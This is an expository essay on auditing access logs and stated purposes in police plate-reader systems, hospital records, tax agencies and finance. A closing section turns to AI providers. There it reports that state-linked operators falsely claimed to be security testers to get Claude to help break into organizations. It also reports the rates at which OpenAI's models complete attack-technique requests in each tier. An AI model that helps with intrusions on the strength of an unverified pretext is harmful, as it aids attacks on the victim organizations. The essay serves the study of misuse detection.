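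One way to estimate the missing number is to check how many of the misusers independently exposed by victims and reporters had already been flagged by the software. If outsiders exposed 40 misusers at agencies that use Audit Assistance, and the software had already flagged 24 of them, it would be catching about 60% of the misuse that outsiders notice. It could catch quieter misuse at a quite different rate, but this estimate would still be far more informative than a list of arrests. Flock and its customers have the records needed to make the comparison. A department could also test the software directly by having a trusted officer run suspicious-looking searches for a volunteer's car, then waiting to see whether anyone asks about them.

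## Studies of complete access logs in hospitals and police forces

A complete access log shows the total number of users and searches, which a collection of known cases does not. It also shows how informative the stated reasons are, and it may contain patterns that no victim or colleague complained about. Because the log does not record users' true purposes, researchers and auditors have to judge searches by other evidence, such as a matching appointment or the wording of the stated reason. The amount of misuse they find depends largely on which evidence they use.

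### Driver records in Minnesota

In fiscal year 2012, more than 11,000 Minnesota law enforcement employees ran about 3.8 million queries on the state's driver's license website. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (2013) counted a use as inappropriate if it had no permissible purpose or relied on invalid privileges. This included work-related searches that the law did not allow, even if the user meant no harm. State records of that year's investigations showed that 88 employees had misused the website.

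That is one user in 125, compared with roughly one in 3,000 for the known Flock cases. The rates are not strictly comparable, because Minnesota's definition is much broader. The Minnesota figure is also a minimum, since the 88 came from investigations and the two agencies that kept the query records did little monitoring for misuse. According to CBS News, the state suspended 28 of the 88 and sent letters to 44, and two lost their jobs.

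The legislative auditor also looked for patterns in the whole log. Over half the users, at least 5,500 people, had searched for people who shared their name or surname, or had searched disproportionately for one sex. That is more than 60 times the number of confirmed misusers. The auditor called these searches "questionable", but many were probably innocent. In Minnesota, an officer named Johnson will routinely stop other Johnsons, and a detective who investigates sexual assaults may look up far more men than women. The auditor recommended that police chiefs check their own employees' searches more often, because chiefs know who was on duty and what each person was working on.

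A separate Minnesota database of incident reports had only 333 searches that year, few enough for one person to read them all. Even so, the officials who audited it did not always require a complete justification for a search.

### Emergency override in hospitals

A hospital's emergency override, or "break the glass" system, lets an employee who lacks permission to open a record do so immediately after seeing a warning and entering a reason. Somebody is supposed to review the access later, which is practical only if overrides are rare.

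Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on overrides, and found them too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the reasons were preset or uninformative. The informative reasons did show which ordinary tasks the normal permissions failed to cover. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 employees, about 45% of users, had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves. Because overrides were this common, using one was almost no evidence that an employee was snooping.

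Portuguese law restricts genetic information to certain specialists. At a hospital in Porto, from May 2009, anyone else who tried to open a genetic report saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason to continue. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, covers the log up to December 2012. Staff outside the authorized group made 5,608 of the 6,175 attempts (91%). They gave up at the warning 2,537 times (45%) and went ahead 3,071 times.

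Users abandoned almost half of these accesses at the warning and reason field, but that figure may overstate how many accesses the controls prevented. Of those who gave up, 93% closed the browser, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that some may have mistaken the warning for an error and restarted. One of the heaviest users of the override abandoned 128 of 259 attempts, which looks more like closing a window and trying again than having second thoughts.

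The comparison with the period before the warning is also ambiguous. Unauthorized staff opened about 47 genetic reports a month before the warning and about 70 a month afterwards, while the number of available reports grew from 2,875 to 7,774. Because accesses grew more slowly than available reports, the warning may have deterred some staff, but there was no comparison group to test this.

Users could pick one of two preset reasons or write their own. They chose urgency for 40% of the overrides and membership of the authorized group for 27%. The three people who overrode the restriction most often had settled into a routine:

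| User | Overrides | Usual reason | Times given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 137 | Urgent need to see the report | 134 |
| B | 131 | Belongs, or should belong, to the authorized group | 131 |
| C | 126 | Requested the patient's exam | 124 |

All three may have been telling the truth. A doctor who orders genetic tests every week has the same good reason each time, and user B may have belonged on the authorized list. But if one of user B's 131 overrides was improper, the stated reasons would not help an auditor find it.

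Just over half of the reasons that users wrote themselves stated that the user was the patient's doctor and had requested the exam. The hospital presumably recorded who ordered each exam, so software could have checked this claim, or looked up the order without asking the doctor anything.

### Explaining accesses from other records

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) developed a general version of that check in *Explanation-Based Auditing*. They observed that most proper accesses to a medical record leave traces elsewhere in the hospital's database, so their software looks for a chain of records linking the patient to the employee who opened the chart. If the patient had an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why he opened the chart. If the appointment was with a colleague in Dr. Dave's department, a longer chain through the department may explain the access, but an appointment with a doctor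 who has no link to him would not.

Fabbri and LeFevre call each type of chain an explanation template. An administrator can write templates by hand, or the software can propose those that account for at least 1% of the accesses it examines, and the administrator then approves the sensible ones.

The researchers tested the method on one week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, in which about 12,000 employees made 4.5 million accesses to the records of 124,000 patients. The simplest templates explained 90% of accesses, but most of these were by employees who had opened the same chart before. An employee's first access to a chart was harder to explain. About 75% of first accesses involved a patient with some recorded event, such as an appointment, but the record usually named only the main doctor, not the nurses.

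The software therefore inferred who worked together by grouping employees who opened the same patients' charts during the first six days. One group clearly matched the cancer center. Another matched psychiatric care and included the medical students training there that week, whom a list of permanent staff would have missed. A teammate's appointment with a patient could then explain why a nurse had opened that patient's chart.

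| Accesses | Records used | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | Appointments, visits, documents, earlier accesses | 90% |
| All, seventh day | The same, plus inferred teams | Over 94% |
| First only | Appointments, visits, documents | 11% |
| First only, seventh day | The same, plus lab, medication and X-ray records and inferred teams | 73% |

Grouping employees into teams makes the software more likely to explain accesses by employees who had no reason to open a chart. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of invented accesses that paired employees and patients at random. With broad teams and the first three kinds of record, more than 90% of the first accesses that the software explained were real. After they added lab, medication and X-ray records, the figure fell to 66%.

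Real snooping is also harder to recognize than a random pairing. The nurse in the earlier example would have a good explanation on record, because the neighbor was a patient on the nurse's own ward. Treating repeat accesses as explained creates another gap. In the hospital email trial, nearly all repeated accesses involved the same patient as before, so this rule would have cleared them, although the first access could still have stood out.

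Fabbri and LeFevre rejected asking employees for a reason each time because it would burden the employees. Their method also makes explanations harder to fake, because an employee can type any reason but would struggle to invent an appointment or a lab order without someone noticing. But a typed reason can describe something the database lacks, such as a request for help that a colleague made in the corridor. A hospital could combine the two and ask for a reason only when the software finds no explanation.

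### The accesses left over

At Michigan's volume, explaining 94% of accesses would still leave about 270,000 unexplained each week. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital, so many of these accesses probably reflect missing records rather than snooping.

Fabbri later turned the research into a company, Maize Analytics. A slide in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) advertised that the product filtered out 95% to 99% of accesses and ranked accesses by how suspicious they looked. CPS-VO, a website for security researchers, describes a project that evaluated the method at a health system with about a billion logged accesses a year. Even if software explained 99% of those, staff would still have about 27,000 a day to review, so ranking is essential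 at this scale.

More recent work has not settled how well such software finds misuse. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that the early research lacked validated measures, had little context for interpreting each access, and mostly studied single hospitals. The share of accesses explained measures how much reading the software saves. To measure how much misuse it catches, researchers would need a set of accesses already known to be improper.

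Denmark has applied a similar idea nationally. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* describes a system that checks hospital admissions, payments to family doctors, and referrals to specialists for evidence of a treatment relationship. If a family doctor or specialist opens a record without one, the patient receives a letter. Patients can also read their own access logs, and officials check a random sample twice a year. These checks find a small number of abuses each year, some serious enough to lead to a criminal sentence. A patient who receives a letter may recognize the doctor as a former partner, which an auditor would have no way of knowing.

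### What police enter as a reason

Police could check a plate search against a case file in much the same way, but outsiders who obtain plate-reader logs rarely have the case files, so they mostly analyze the wording of the stated reasons.

Much of the text in purpose fields is too vague to analyze. Ban the Cams' *Waukesha Sheriff Flock system data raises questions* (2025), a campaign site's summary of a log analysis, reports more than 6,700 searches in which one Wisconsin sheriff's office gave only the word "investigation" as the reason. A news report reposted by IRTF Cleveland, an activist group, found thousands of searches in Cleveland's logs labeled "other-investigation" or "other-other". These counts don't show how many of the searches were improper.

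Officers who enter more specific reasons are sometimes surprisingly frank. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) analyzed millions of Flock searches and reported in 2026 that police were using the cameras for minor matters. Officers at 26 agencies had run searches over noise complaints. The police of Buford City Schools in Georgia had run more than 375 searches to check whether families lived in the school district, often entering just "RV" for "residency verification". These made up more than half of the agency's searches over 15 months, and some covered more than 5,800 camera networks.

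The school district defended the searches as a legitimate way to detect residency fraud. An audit that checked only whether officers had followed their employer's policy would presumably have found no violation. EFF objects to the policy itself and argues that police should need a warrant. Its analysis shows that a log with honest reasons can reveal practices that an organization permits and the public may not have known about, even when no employee has broken a rule.

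The wording can also mislead. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged a search as "Employment Background", which suggests they were vetting a job applicant. The chief told EFF that this was a "poor choice of words" and that a background check had turned up a possible violation of a protective order. A reader of the log could not have guessed this explanation and would need other records to confirm it. When EFF asked police in Delhi Township, Ohio, about their school residency searches, the department promised to change how it documents them.

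Menus of reasons leave even less to interpret than typed reasons. Paul Shannon, an activist who helped build a public site for reading Ohio search logs, told Matter News that typed reasons had at least shown which agencies cared about giving a valid one (*Columbus City Council meets to discuss Flock amid rising public scrutiny*).

### Immigration searches in Columbus

In July 2026, police in Columbus, Ohio, published an audit of about 19.6 million searches of the city's cameras since November 2023. The city council had requested it out of concern about immigration enforcement, which a mayor's order bars Columbus police from assisting. The audit identified up to 15,577 searches (0.08%) as possibly related to immigration.

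WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026) reports that federal agencies such as the Border Patrol ran more than 700 of these searches. Agencies with formal agreements to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran about 600, and other police forces ran most of the rest. Columbus police ran only 20, including six by one person who had entered "ICE".

The total could be too high or too low. A deputy chief pointed out that a reason mentioning Homeland Security may refer to a human trafficking or child abuse case. Critics quoted in WYSU's *Ginther orders Columbus police to stop statewide sharing of Flock cameras* noted that users can enter any reason they like, so an officer could easily hide an immigration search.

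The audit also failed to flag a Columbus officer's alleged misuse of the cameras in 2024, which was unrelated to immigration but fell within the period audited. The mayor suspended use of the cameras in September because of the allegation. A USA Today database showed that the officer had searched for one vehicle more than 200 times, according to WYSU's *Ginther suspends Columbus' use of Flock license plate cameras* (2026), although WYSU's *Columbus begins covering up the city's 65 Flock cameras* (2026) mentions only "dozens" of searches. Police said the searches were not part of an investigation, and relieved the officer of duty while the city looked into them. Checking logs for immigration-related reasons would not reveal repeated searches for one plate, so the audit's result is little evidence about other kinds of misuse.

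The denominator also affects how serious a number looks. The officer's 200 searches were one in 98,000 of the 19.6 million total, but outside agencies probably ran most of that total. In Cleveland, the city's own police made about 1% of nearly 8 million searches, according to Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland may extend its Flock license plate reader contract*. If the share in Columbus was similar, the officer's searches were about one in 1,000 of the department's own.

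The reports from Columbus prompted the sheriff of surrounding Franklin County to review his office's searches. That review flagged a deputy for potential misuse, according to WYSU's *Franklin County Sheriff's Office investigating potential misuse of Flock cameras by deputy* (2026). The sheriff did not disclose what the deputy had been looking for.

### Audits that found no misuse

Some police audits find no misuse, but the value of that result depends on what the auditors checked. Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026) reports that the searches reviewed in the California city had legitimate purposes, such as finding stolen vehicles. The article does not give the number of searches or say whether the auditors compared the stated reasons with case files. If they relied on the reasons alone, an officer who falsely entered "stolen vehicle"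 would have passed the audit.

The police in Lexington, Kentucky, describe a much better test. Taylor (2024), in *Flock Quarterly Audit 2nd Quarter 2024*, reports that a unit separate from the one that runs the cameras drew a random 1% of the quarter's searches, 67 in all. The auditors looked for a case number, a vehicle description and a reason, then tried to confirm each search from dispatch notes, incident reports or vehicle records. They confirmed 65 this way and sent the other two to the officers' lieutenants, who substantiated them. Some officers had given no reason beyond a case number, so the department retrained its sergeants and lieutenants on what to enter.

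Checking other records makes it much harder to pass off a personal search as police work, but 67 searches are too few to show that misuse was rare. If 4.4% of the roughly 6,700 searches that quarter had been improper, or nearly 300, a random sample of 67 would still have included none of them about one time in 20. If the auditors could recognize only half of the improper searches they read, they would have had the same chance of finding none even if almost 9% of all searches had been improper.

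The Lexington auditors also removed duplicate entries before drawing the sample. This stops one widened search from counting several times, but it could also hide repeated searches for the same car, which are the clearest sign of stalking. Depending on how the auditors defined a duplicate, 200 such searches might have become one entry with a 1% chance of selection. Counting the searches for each plate before removing duplicates would avoid the problem and take an auditor a few minutes with a spreadsheet.

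## Official inspections of who reads the logs

The Lexington police did carry out their audit. Many organizations promise audits in their policies, but outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone does them. State auditors, anti-corruption commissions and privacy regulators can demand the records and question the people responsible. Their findings show in detail how a failure comes about, but not how common it is, since they usually inspect only a handful of organizations, sometimes because something has already gone wrong.

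### Plate readers in California

California law requires police agencies that search plate-reader data to audit their systems periodically. The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) examined the Fresno and Los Angeles police departments and the Marin and Sacramento county sheriff's offices. None of the four had audited its employees' searches.

The explanations for the lack of auditing were mundane. Fresno's plate-reader administrator thought the department's audit division was responsible, but the sergeant in charge of that division had never heard of the requirement. Marin's administrator had not heard of it either. Sacramento's written policy gave the job to its administrator. One administrator said her predecessor had not told her about it, and her successor said he lacked the staff. In Los Angeles, where 13,000 employees had access, administrators could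 see the searches only by asking a contractor's engineer to extract them. The department recognized this problem in 2015 and obtained an audit tool, but later software updates broke it.

Apparently nobody at these agencies had decided against auditing. A skipped audit doesn't lead to a complaint or missing money, so nothing prompted anyone to notice that audits weren't being done.

Poor search records would have made audits difficult. Los Angeles required a case number, but some users entered "investigation" or a description of the car instead. Sacramento required neither a case number nor a reason, and its users left both fields blank in 66% of searches over six months. The California State Auditor concluded that such entries make it nearly impossible to identify misuse. The lack of audits probably also contributed to the poor entries, because no auditor was correcting users who entered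 something other than a case number.

The state's inspectors also searched each agency's internal-affairs records back to January 2016 and found no cases of plate-reader misuse. They did not treat this as proof that none had occurred, because misuse could easily have gone unnoticed, as it usually does when an agency never audits.

Fresno and Marin began reviewing searches after the state's inspection started. In both places the reviewer also used the system, which British standards forbid. Marin's administrator looked for searches with no stated reason or a nonsensical one. That check would catch a reason like "la la la la" but not a false claim of "stolen vehicle". According to the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 14 Responses*, Fresno later reported an audit on June 1, 2021, and the state rated its recommendation fully implemented. Inspections can evidently get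 audits started, but that rating doesn't show whether Fresno's auditors could recognize an improper search.

Lack of staff remains a common objection to relying on police audits. When Flock announced its new controls in August 2026, the Institute for Justice replied that its lawsuit against Norfolk had shown understaffed auditors cannot review searches effectively.

### Twenty years without an audit program

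Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission held nine days of public hearings on how seven Australian public agencies protect personal records. Its report, *Operation Impala* (2020), found that the state police logged every use of their main database but rarely examined the log unless someone complained. In November 2000, the commission's predecessor had recommended a continuing program of random and targeted audits, but almost 20 years later the police had not introduced one.

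The police commissioner acknowledged at the hearings that about one in 75 members of the force was misusing the database. That rate is higher than Minnesota's one in 125, and it may be an underestimate, since a force that mainly reacts to complaints won't find misuse that nobody complains about.

A chief superintendent testified that manually auditing even a single-digit percentage of searches would be almost impossible because there were so many. But a small sample can reveal a problem however large the log is. If 1% of searches were improper and auditors could recognize them, a random sample of 500 would have a 99.3% chance of containing at least one. Such a sample would rarely catch a particular officer, but it would help the force decide whether to look harder. The chief superintendent accepted that auditors could sample a smaller group of records, such as those of vulnerable people.

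The software was also able to alert a chosen person whenever anyone opened a flagged record. The police did not use these alerts to protect victims of domestic violence, whose former partners may be police officers or know one. The commissioner was reluctant to flag victims because someone recorded as a victim one night may be the accused the next. But the database already identified people with protection orders, so the force could have started by flagging them.

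The state transport department had the most advanced system of the seven. Its software checked the logs overnight for excessive or out-of-hours access, and compliance staff could act on the results the next day. However, the two quick detections that its chief information officer described came from other checks. Monitoring of outgoing email caught an employee sending out their son's driving record, and a photograph mismatch exposed another who had used a customer's details to make a false proof-of-age card. Both checks relied on evidence left by what the employees did with the information, so neither would have caught an employee who only read a record.

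The commission argued that conducting audits and telling staff about them "provides sufficient incentive not to misuse information". That is too optimistic, since almost a fifth of the money still went missing in the Indonesian villages Olken studied, where officials knew an audit was certain. The commission recommended that every agency should audit the riskiest records each quarter until it has software that can search for unusual access.

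### Hospital alerts waiting for a reader

Two Queensland hospital services did have such software. It searched for employees who had opened the records of patients with the same name as their own, but it produced far more alerts than the staff could assess. The Mackay service had a backlog of about 1,000. The Gold Coast service gave the commission these figures:

| Financial year | Possible breaches identified | Substantiated | Awaiting assessment or investigation |
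|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 (before the software) | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 2016–17 | 198 | 10 | 188 |
| 2017–18 | 1,655 | 20 | 1,635 |
| 2018–19 | 877 | 18 | 859 |

In the three years with the software, the Gold Coast service resolved 48 of 2,730 possible breaches, or less than 2%. That was still an improvement on the six breaches substantiated in the year before. All 48 were real, but staff may have begun with the clearest cases, so the others may not all have been. Even so, the service reported that 7.5% of its staff had broken the rules in 2017–18, counting everyone named in a possible breach, including those whose cases nobody had assessed.

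A Mackay executive estimated that one additional employee could clear the backlog there in a year, which is four or five alerts per working day. At that pace, one person would need almost three years to clear the Gold Coast backlog. Mackay handled new alerts in order of possible harm and gave priority to domestic violence victims. Police in Victoria, another Australian state, had spent almost two years refining similar software to raise fewer and more accurate alerts.

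A backlog also weakens deterrence, because an employee who opens a relative's record and hears nothing for two years will reasonably conclude that nobody noticed. The American hospital that emailed staff the same night avoided this problem by not waiting for an investigation. Queensland's hospitals could have done the same with their same-name alerts, using almost no staff time.

Regulators have sometimes penalized hospitals for failures like these. In 2019 the Dutch data-protection authority fined HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, €460,000 after dozens of employees opened a television celebrity's medical record without being involved in her care. The hospital used its log to identify the employees, 85 of whom received warnings. But the authority found that the hospital had broken Dutch privacy rules by not checking its logs regularly enough, and also that its login procedure was too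 weak. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000.

Celebrity cases are the easiest to audit because the hospital knows which record to check. Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago fired dozens of employees in 2019 for opening the records of the actor Jussie Smollett, according to The Hospitalist (2023). A hospital would probably not do a special review of who opened an ordinary patient's record, even if the patient's neighbor worked there.

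The same article reports a settlement between the U.S. health department and Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state. Investigators alleged that 23 emergency-department security guards had used their own logins to open the records of 419 patients. The hospital paid $240,000 without admitting guilt and agreed to two years of monitoring. It also had to analyze and reduce its security risks. The health department learned about the snooping from a breach notification, so someone had recognized the misuse before the department became involved.

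A compliance specialist quoted in the article asked why security guards could open medical records at all. A hospital can probably remove most of a guard's access to patients' charts, though not a nurse's. Removing access for employees who rarely need the records prevents misuse that a log could at best reveal afterwards.

### Britain stops requiring police to log their reasons

Under the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, police logs must make it possible to establish the justification each time someone looks at a record containing personal data. Britain adopted the rule while it was still an EU member. Section 62 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* required logs to show the justification, date and time in every case, but the user's identity only "so far as possible". It was therefore stricter about the justification, which a person has to supply, than about the user's identity, even though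 a computer can easily record which account opened a file.

Many systems could not record a reason for access. Systems set up before May 6, 2016 were exempt from the logging rules until May 2023 if complying would take disproportionate effort, and the government then extended the exemption to May 2026. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Data Protection Act 2018 (Transitional Provision) Regulations 2023* (2023) explained that some off-the-shelf systems had no way to enter a justification for every access. Without the extension, officers might have had to write their reasons on paper. Twelve EU countries had also postponed the logging rules for older systems.

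The Home Office also announced that it wanted to abolish the duty to record a justification, on the grounds that this part of the log was the hardest to automate and was "rarely used as a tool in misconduct investigations".

The first bill to abolish the requirement to log a justification lapsed before the 2024 election. The new government included the change in its own bill and defended it in the *Data (Use and Access) Bill factsheet* (2024), arguing that people who misuse data are very unlikely to enter an honest reason. It estimated that the change would save up to 1.5 million hours of police time and about £42.8 million a year. The bill became law on June 19, 2025, as Computer Weekly's *UK data reforms become law* (2025) reported. Its section *Logging of law enforcement processing* deletes the words "justification for, and" from the rules on consulting and disclosing data. Police must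 still log the date and time and, where possible, the user. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025, updated June 2026) confirms that the change is in force.

British police may still ask users for reasons, and in some systems they must. Under the Home Office's 2025 standards for auditing plate-reader searches, reviewers are to check that the user fully recorded the reason. The department kept the stated-purpose field for one of its most intrusive search tools while arguing that written justifications generally had little value.

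### The dispute over the repeal

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, led the opposition to the repeal in the House of Lords. Computer Weekly's *Reassessing UK law enforcement data adequacy* reports his argument that it would remove evidence of malicious intent and any deterrent effect of having to give a reason. Owen Sayers, a consultant who has worked on national police systems, added that a recorded reason can protect honest officers from false accusations. He thought the real reason for the repeal was that the government had not paid to upgrade old systems and had bought new ones with the same defect.

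Thomas Barrett, a data-protection specialist who has advised the Home Office, supported the repeal. He expected a dishonest officer to enter something bland, such as "routine checks", and thought police should concentrate on reliably recording who opened a file and when. The theory of cheap talk supports his expectation, and American officers have entered equally bland reasons.

The estimated saving is harder to accept. At ten seconds per entry, 1.5 million hours would cover 540 million entries a year. But Clement-Jones told the Lords that police systems "very rarely" captured a justification. If he was right, officers cannot have been spending nearly that much time entering justifications. The repeal would then mostly have avoided the future burden of obeying the law. That is a real benefit, but it would not free up time officers were already spending. Sayers also said that the published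 impact assessments did not support the government's figures.

Critics warned that the repeal could endanger the flow of police data from the EU, which depends on Britain protecting the data adequately. In July 2025 the European Commission nevertheless proposed extending its approval of Britain's protections until December 2031. The European Data Protection Board, made up of data-protection regulators, reviewed the proposal in *Opinion 27/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025). The board discussed logging, but its summary of the main findings concentrates on other matters, such as transfers to third countries and automated decisions.

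### Why the reasons were rarely used

The Home Office's memorandum does not state how often misconduct investigators used the recorded reasons or how many systems recorded them. The first figure would be hard to interpret without the second. Home Office statistics cited by Computer Weekly show 1,630 cases of suspected data misuse by police staff in the year to March 2023. If a tenth of those cases involved a system that recorded reasons, investigators could have used a stated reason in at most 163 of them. Even if every one of those reasons had been valuable, "rarely used" would still have been accurate, because the other 90% of cases would have had no recorded reason to use.

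When officers did record a reason, its value would have depended on the stage of the investigation. After a complaint, detectives can ask the officer what the search was for and look for a matching case. In the Milwaukee case, the strongest evidence was that nobody was investigating the two drivers, which prosecutors could have shown without the stated-purpose field. This supports Barrett's view that investigators mainly need to know who searched and when.

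Sometimes the user's identity is enough to raise questions. Rights & Security International, a campaign group that opposed the bill, cites seven Metropolitan Police officers found guilty of gross misconduct for accessing data about Sarah Everard, a murder victim. An officer with no role in such an investigation would have to explain the access, whatever reason was recorded in the log.

Before anyone complains, however, a stated reason can reveal misuse only if a reviewer compares it with something else. The government's argument about dishonest officers applies well to free text that nobody can check, but much less to case numbers. In the earlier example, finding that the case file had no link to the plate raised the probability of misuse from 0.5% to 3.9%. Parliament removed the general duty without distinguishing between free text and case numbers.

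FBI reviewers also used the reasons entered in the stated-purpose field to find employees who misunderstood the rules. Most of these employees needed correction rather than discipline, so a count of misconduct investigations would include hardly any of this work.

The Home Office's observation therefore has several possible explanations. The reasons may have been useless, few systems may have recorded them, or nobody may have checked them until there was a complaint. The evidence that few systems recorded reasons is fairly strong, because the Home Office itself described systems that could not. To test whether the reasons were useless, it could have had auditors compare a sample of them with case files at a few forces whose systems did record them.

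Software could also, in principle, have copied the case number from the file an officer already had open, and asked for a typed reason only when no file was open. This would have saved most of the typing and given auditors something to check, but it would have required new software. Respondents to an ICO (2025) consultation on the logging rules, who included police representatives, listed limited funding, outdated systems and supplier constraints among their difficulties.

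British police now have to rely more on users knowing about the rest of the log. The ICO's *Who must keep logs?* advises police to tell users that the system records their actions, because this "may act as a deterrent". The word "may" is appropriate, since users learn from the warning only that a record will exist.

### Browsing at the Internal Revenue Service

The U.S. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has struggled with the same problem for more than thirty years. In the early 1990s, investigators found employees looking up the tax returns of relatives, neighbors and celebrities. The agency built software to search the log of its main taxpayer database for signs of browsing. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the software could not distinguish browsing from legitimate work and did not cover several other systems that held tax records.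 The IRS had recorded about 1,500 suspected cases in fiscal years 1994 and 1995 and dismissed 23 employees over them.

A court case also exposed a gap in the law. Richard Czubinski, an IRS employee in Boston, had looked up the returns of a local politician, a prosecutor and a woman he had dated, among others. A jury convicted him of wire fraud and computer fraud. In February 1997 an appeals court overturned the convictions because prosecutors had not shown that he did more than look at the information.

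Congress responded that August with the Taxpayer Browsing Protection Act, which made deliberate browsing a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. A federal employee convicted under it also loses their job. The law increased the penalty and made the rule clear, but it could not improve the software's ability to recognize browsing. It also requires the IRS to notify the taxpayer if prosecutors charge someone with browsing, which might improve detection slightly because the taxpayer may know of other incidents.

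Some browsing continued. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that the IRS had closed 1,694 investigations of suspected unauthorized access or disclosure over ten years and had found violations in 27% of them. These figures don't measure how much browsing the agency missed. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration had concluded in 2020 that most IRS applications lacked audit trails good enough to detect unauthorized access, even if someone reviewed them.

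That same year, a contractor named Charles Littlejohn stole the tax data of thousands of the richest Americans and gave it to ProPublica. He had already taken Donald Trump's returns and given them to The New York Times. According to prosecutors, Littlejohn used broad searches to conceal whose returns he wanted, then uploaded the data to a private website to avoid controls on large transfers. The thefts became public when the two news organizations published their stories, beginning in September 2020.

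Software that looks for repeated searches for one person would have been unlikely to catch a broad query that returned many people at once. An auditor would have needed to ask why a contractor wanted so many records and where the records went. A larger penalty might not have stopped Littlejohn either. He received five years in prison in January 2024, and said in court that he had expected to end up there when he decided to act. In terms of Becker's inequality, he valued disclosure more than he feared a punishment he thought likely. Only a control that prevented the download, or detected it before he passed on the data, could have protected the taxpayers.

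### Tips and monitoring in financial fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about frauds committed by employees, managers and owners against their own organizations. The 2024 survey covered 1,921 cases. Tips exposed 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits exposed 14%, and automated monitoring only about 5%.

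The survey also found that median losses were about half as large at organizations that proactively monitored their data as at those that did not. Monitoring could reduce losses even though it exposed a small share of cases, since it may discourage employees from stealing much or help a manager act on a tip sooner. But the finding is only a correlation, and organizations that monitor their data may also have better managers, more auditors and a hotline for tips. The survey also leaves out undiscovered frauds, and monitoring could affect which frauds are discovered.

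Tips are probably less effective against the misuse of records than against theft. A colleague may notice missing stock or an unexplained new car, but reading a customer's file at a desk looks like normal work.

A case at Morgan Stanley shows how long this can continue. Between 2011 and 2014, an employee, Galen Marsh, ran nearly 6,000 unauthorized searches and copied data on about 730,000 customer accounts to a personal server at home. The bank's software was supposed to restrict employees to data on the customers they served, but it did not work properly for some reports. In 2016, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission found that the bank had neither tested these restrictions nor monitored how employees used the systems, and fined it $1 million. Morgan Stanley discovered the theft only when its routine internet search found some of the data for sale.

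## Declared purposes and usage records of people who use AI

Morgan Stanley knew who Galen Marsh was, what his job was and which customers he served. AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic know much less about most of their customers, who can usually open an account without saying what they want it for. But providers receive the full text of every request, whereas a license plate search contains little more than the plate number and a word or two of explanation.

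The three groups of insiders are customers, employees who use a model through their employer's account, and members of the provider's staff who can open stored conversations.

| Insider | Who holds the log | Who reads it | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The provider | Software, then staff if it flags something | Loss of the account |
| Employee on an employer's account | The provider, with access for the employer's administrators | The employer, if it chooses to | Discipline or dismissal |
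| Provider's own staff | The provider | The provider | Discipline or dismissal |

Customers have the least to lose, because a banned customer can often open a new account. A police officer who loses access to a database can't sign up for another police login. Suppose a fraudster earns $500 from each account before the provider closes it, and a replacement costs $20. Even if the provider catches every account, the fraudster still makes $480 on each one. Bans interrupt this kind of misuse but do little to deter it, unless the provider also reports the customer to the police.

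### Reasons given in conversation

Ordinary chat services have no stated-purpose field, but users often volunteer a reason. Someone asking which medicines are dangerous to take together may add that they are a nurse. The model may then answer more fully, although someone who is not a nurse could make the same claim just as easily.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company links to the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Its operators posed as legitimate security testers. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them.

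The false reason helped the operators get the model to comply, but it didn't protect them from an investigation, because the provider could also see what they had asked the model to do. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several a second, which is faster than a human tester could type. Anthropic's announcement doesn't identify what first raised suspicion, but the company apparently found the misuse in its own records, though only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Few of the police cases were discovered through the organization's own records.

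### Applying for fewer restrictions

Defenders need much of the same help from AI models as attackers do, so a provider that refused all requests for help with attacks would also turn away defenders. For example, organizations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a tester may ask a model exactly what a criminal would ask. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore relax some restrictions for customers who apply, verify their identity and describe their work.

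In OpenAI's security program, Daybreak, the Blue tier covers defensive work such as analyzing malware, and the Red tier adds authorized attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests involving advanced attack techniques. A specialized model available only in the Red tier completed 95.0% of the requests, while the general model completed 2.0% for Blue users and 1.5% for ordinary customers. A dishonest applicant therefore has far more to gain from Red, which OpenAI normally grants only to organizations and only after stronger verification.

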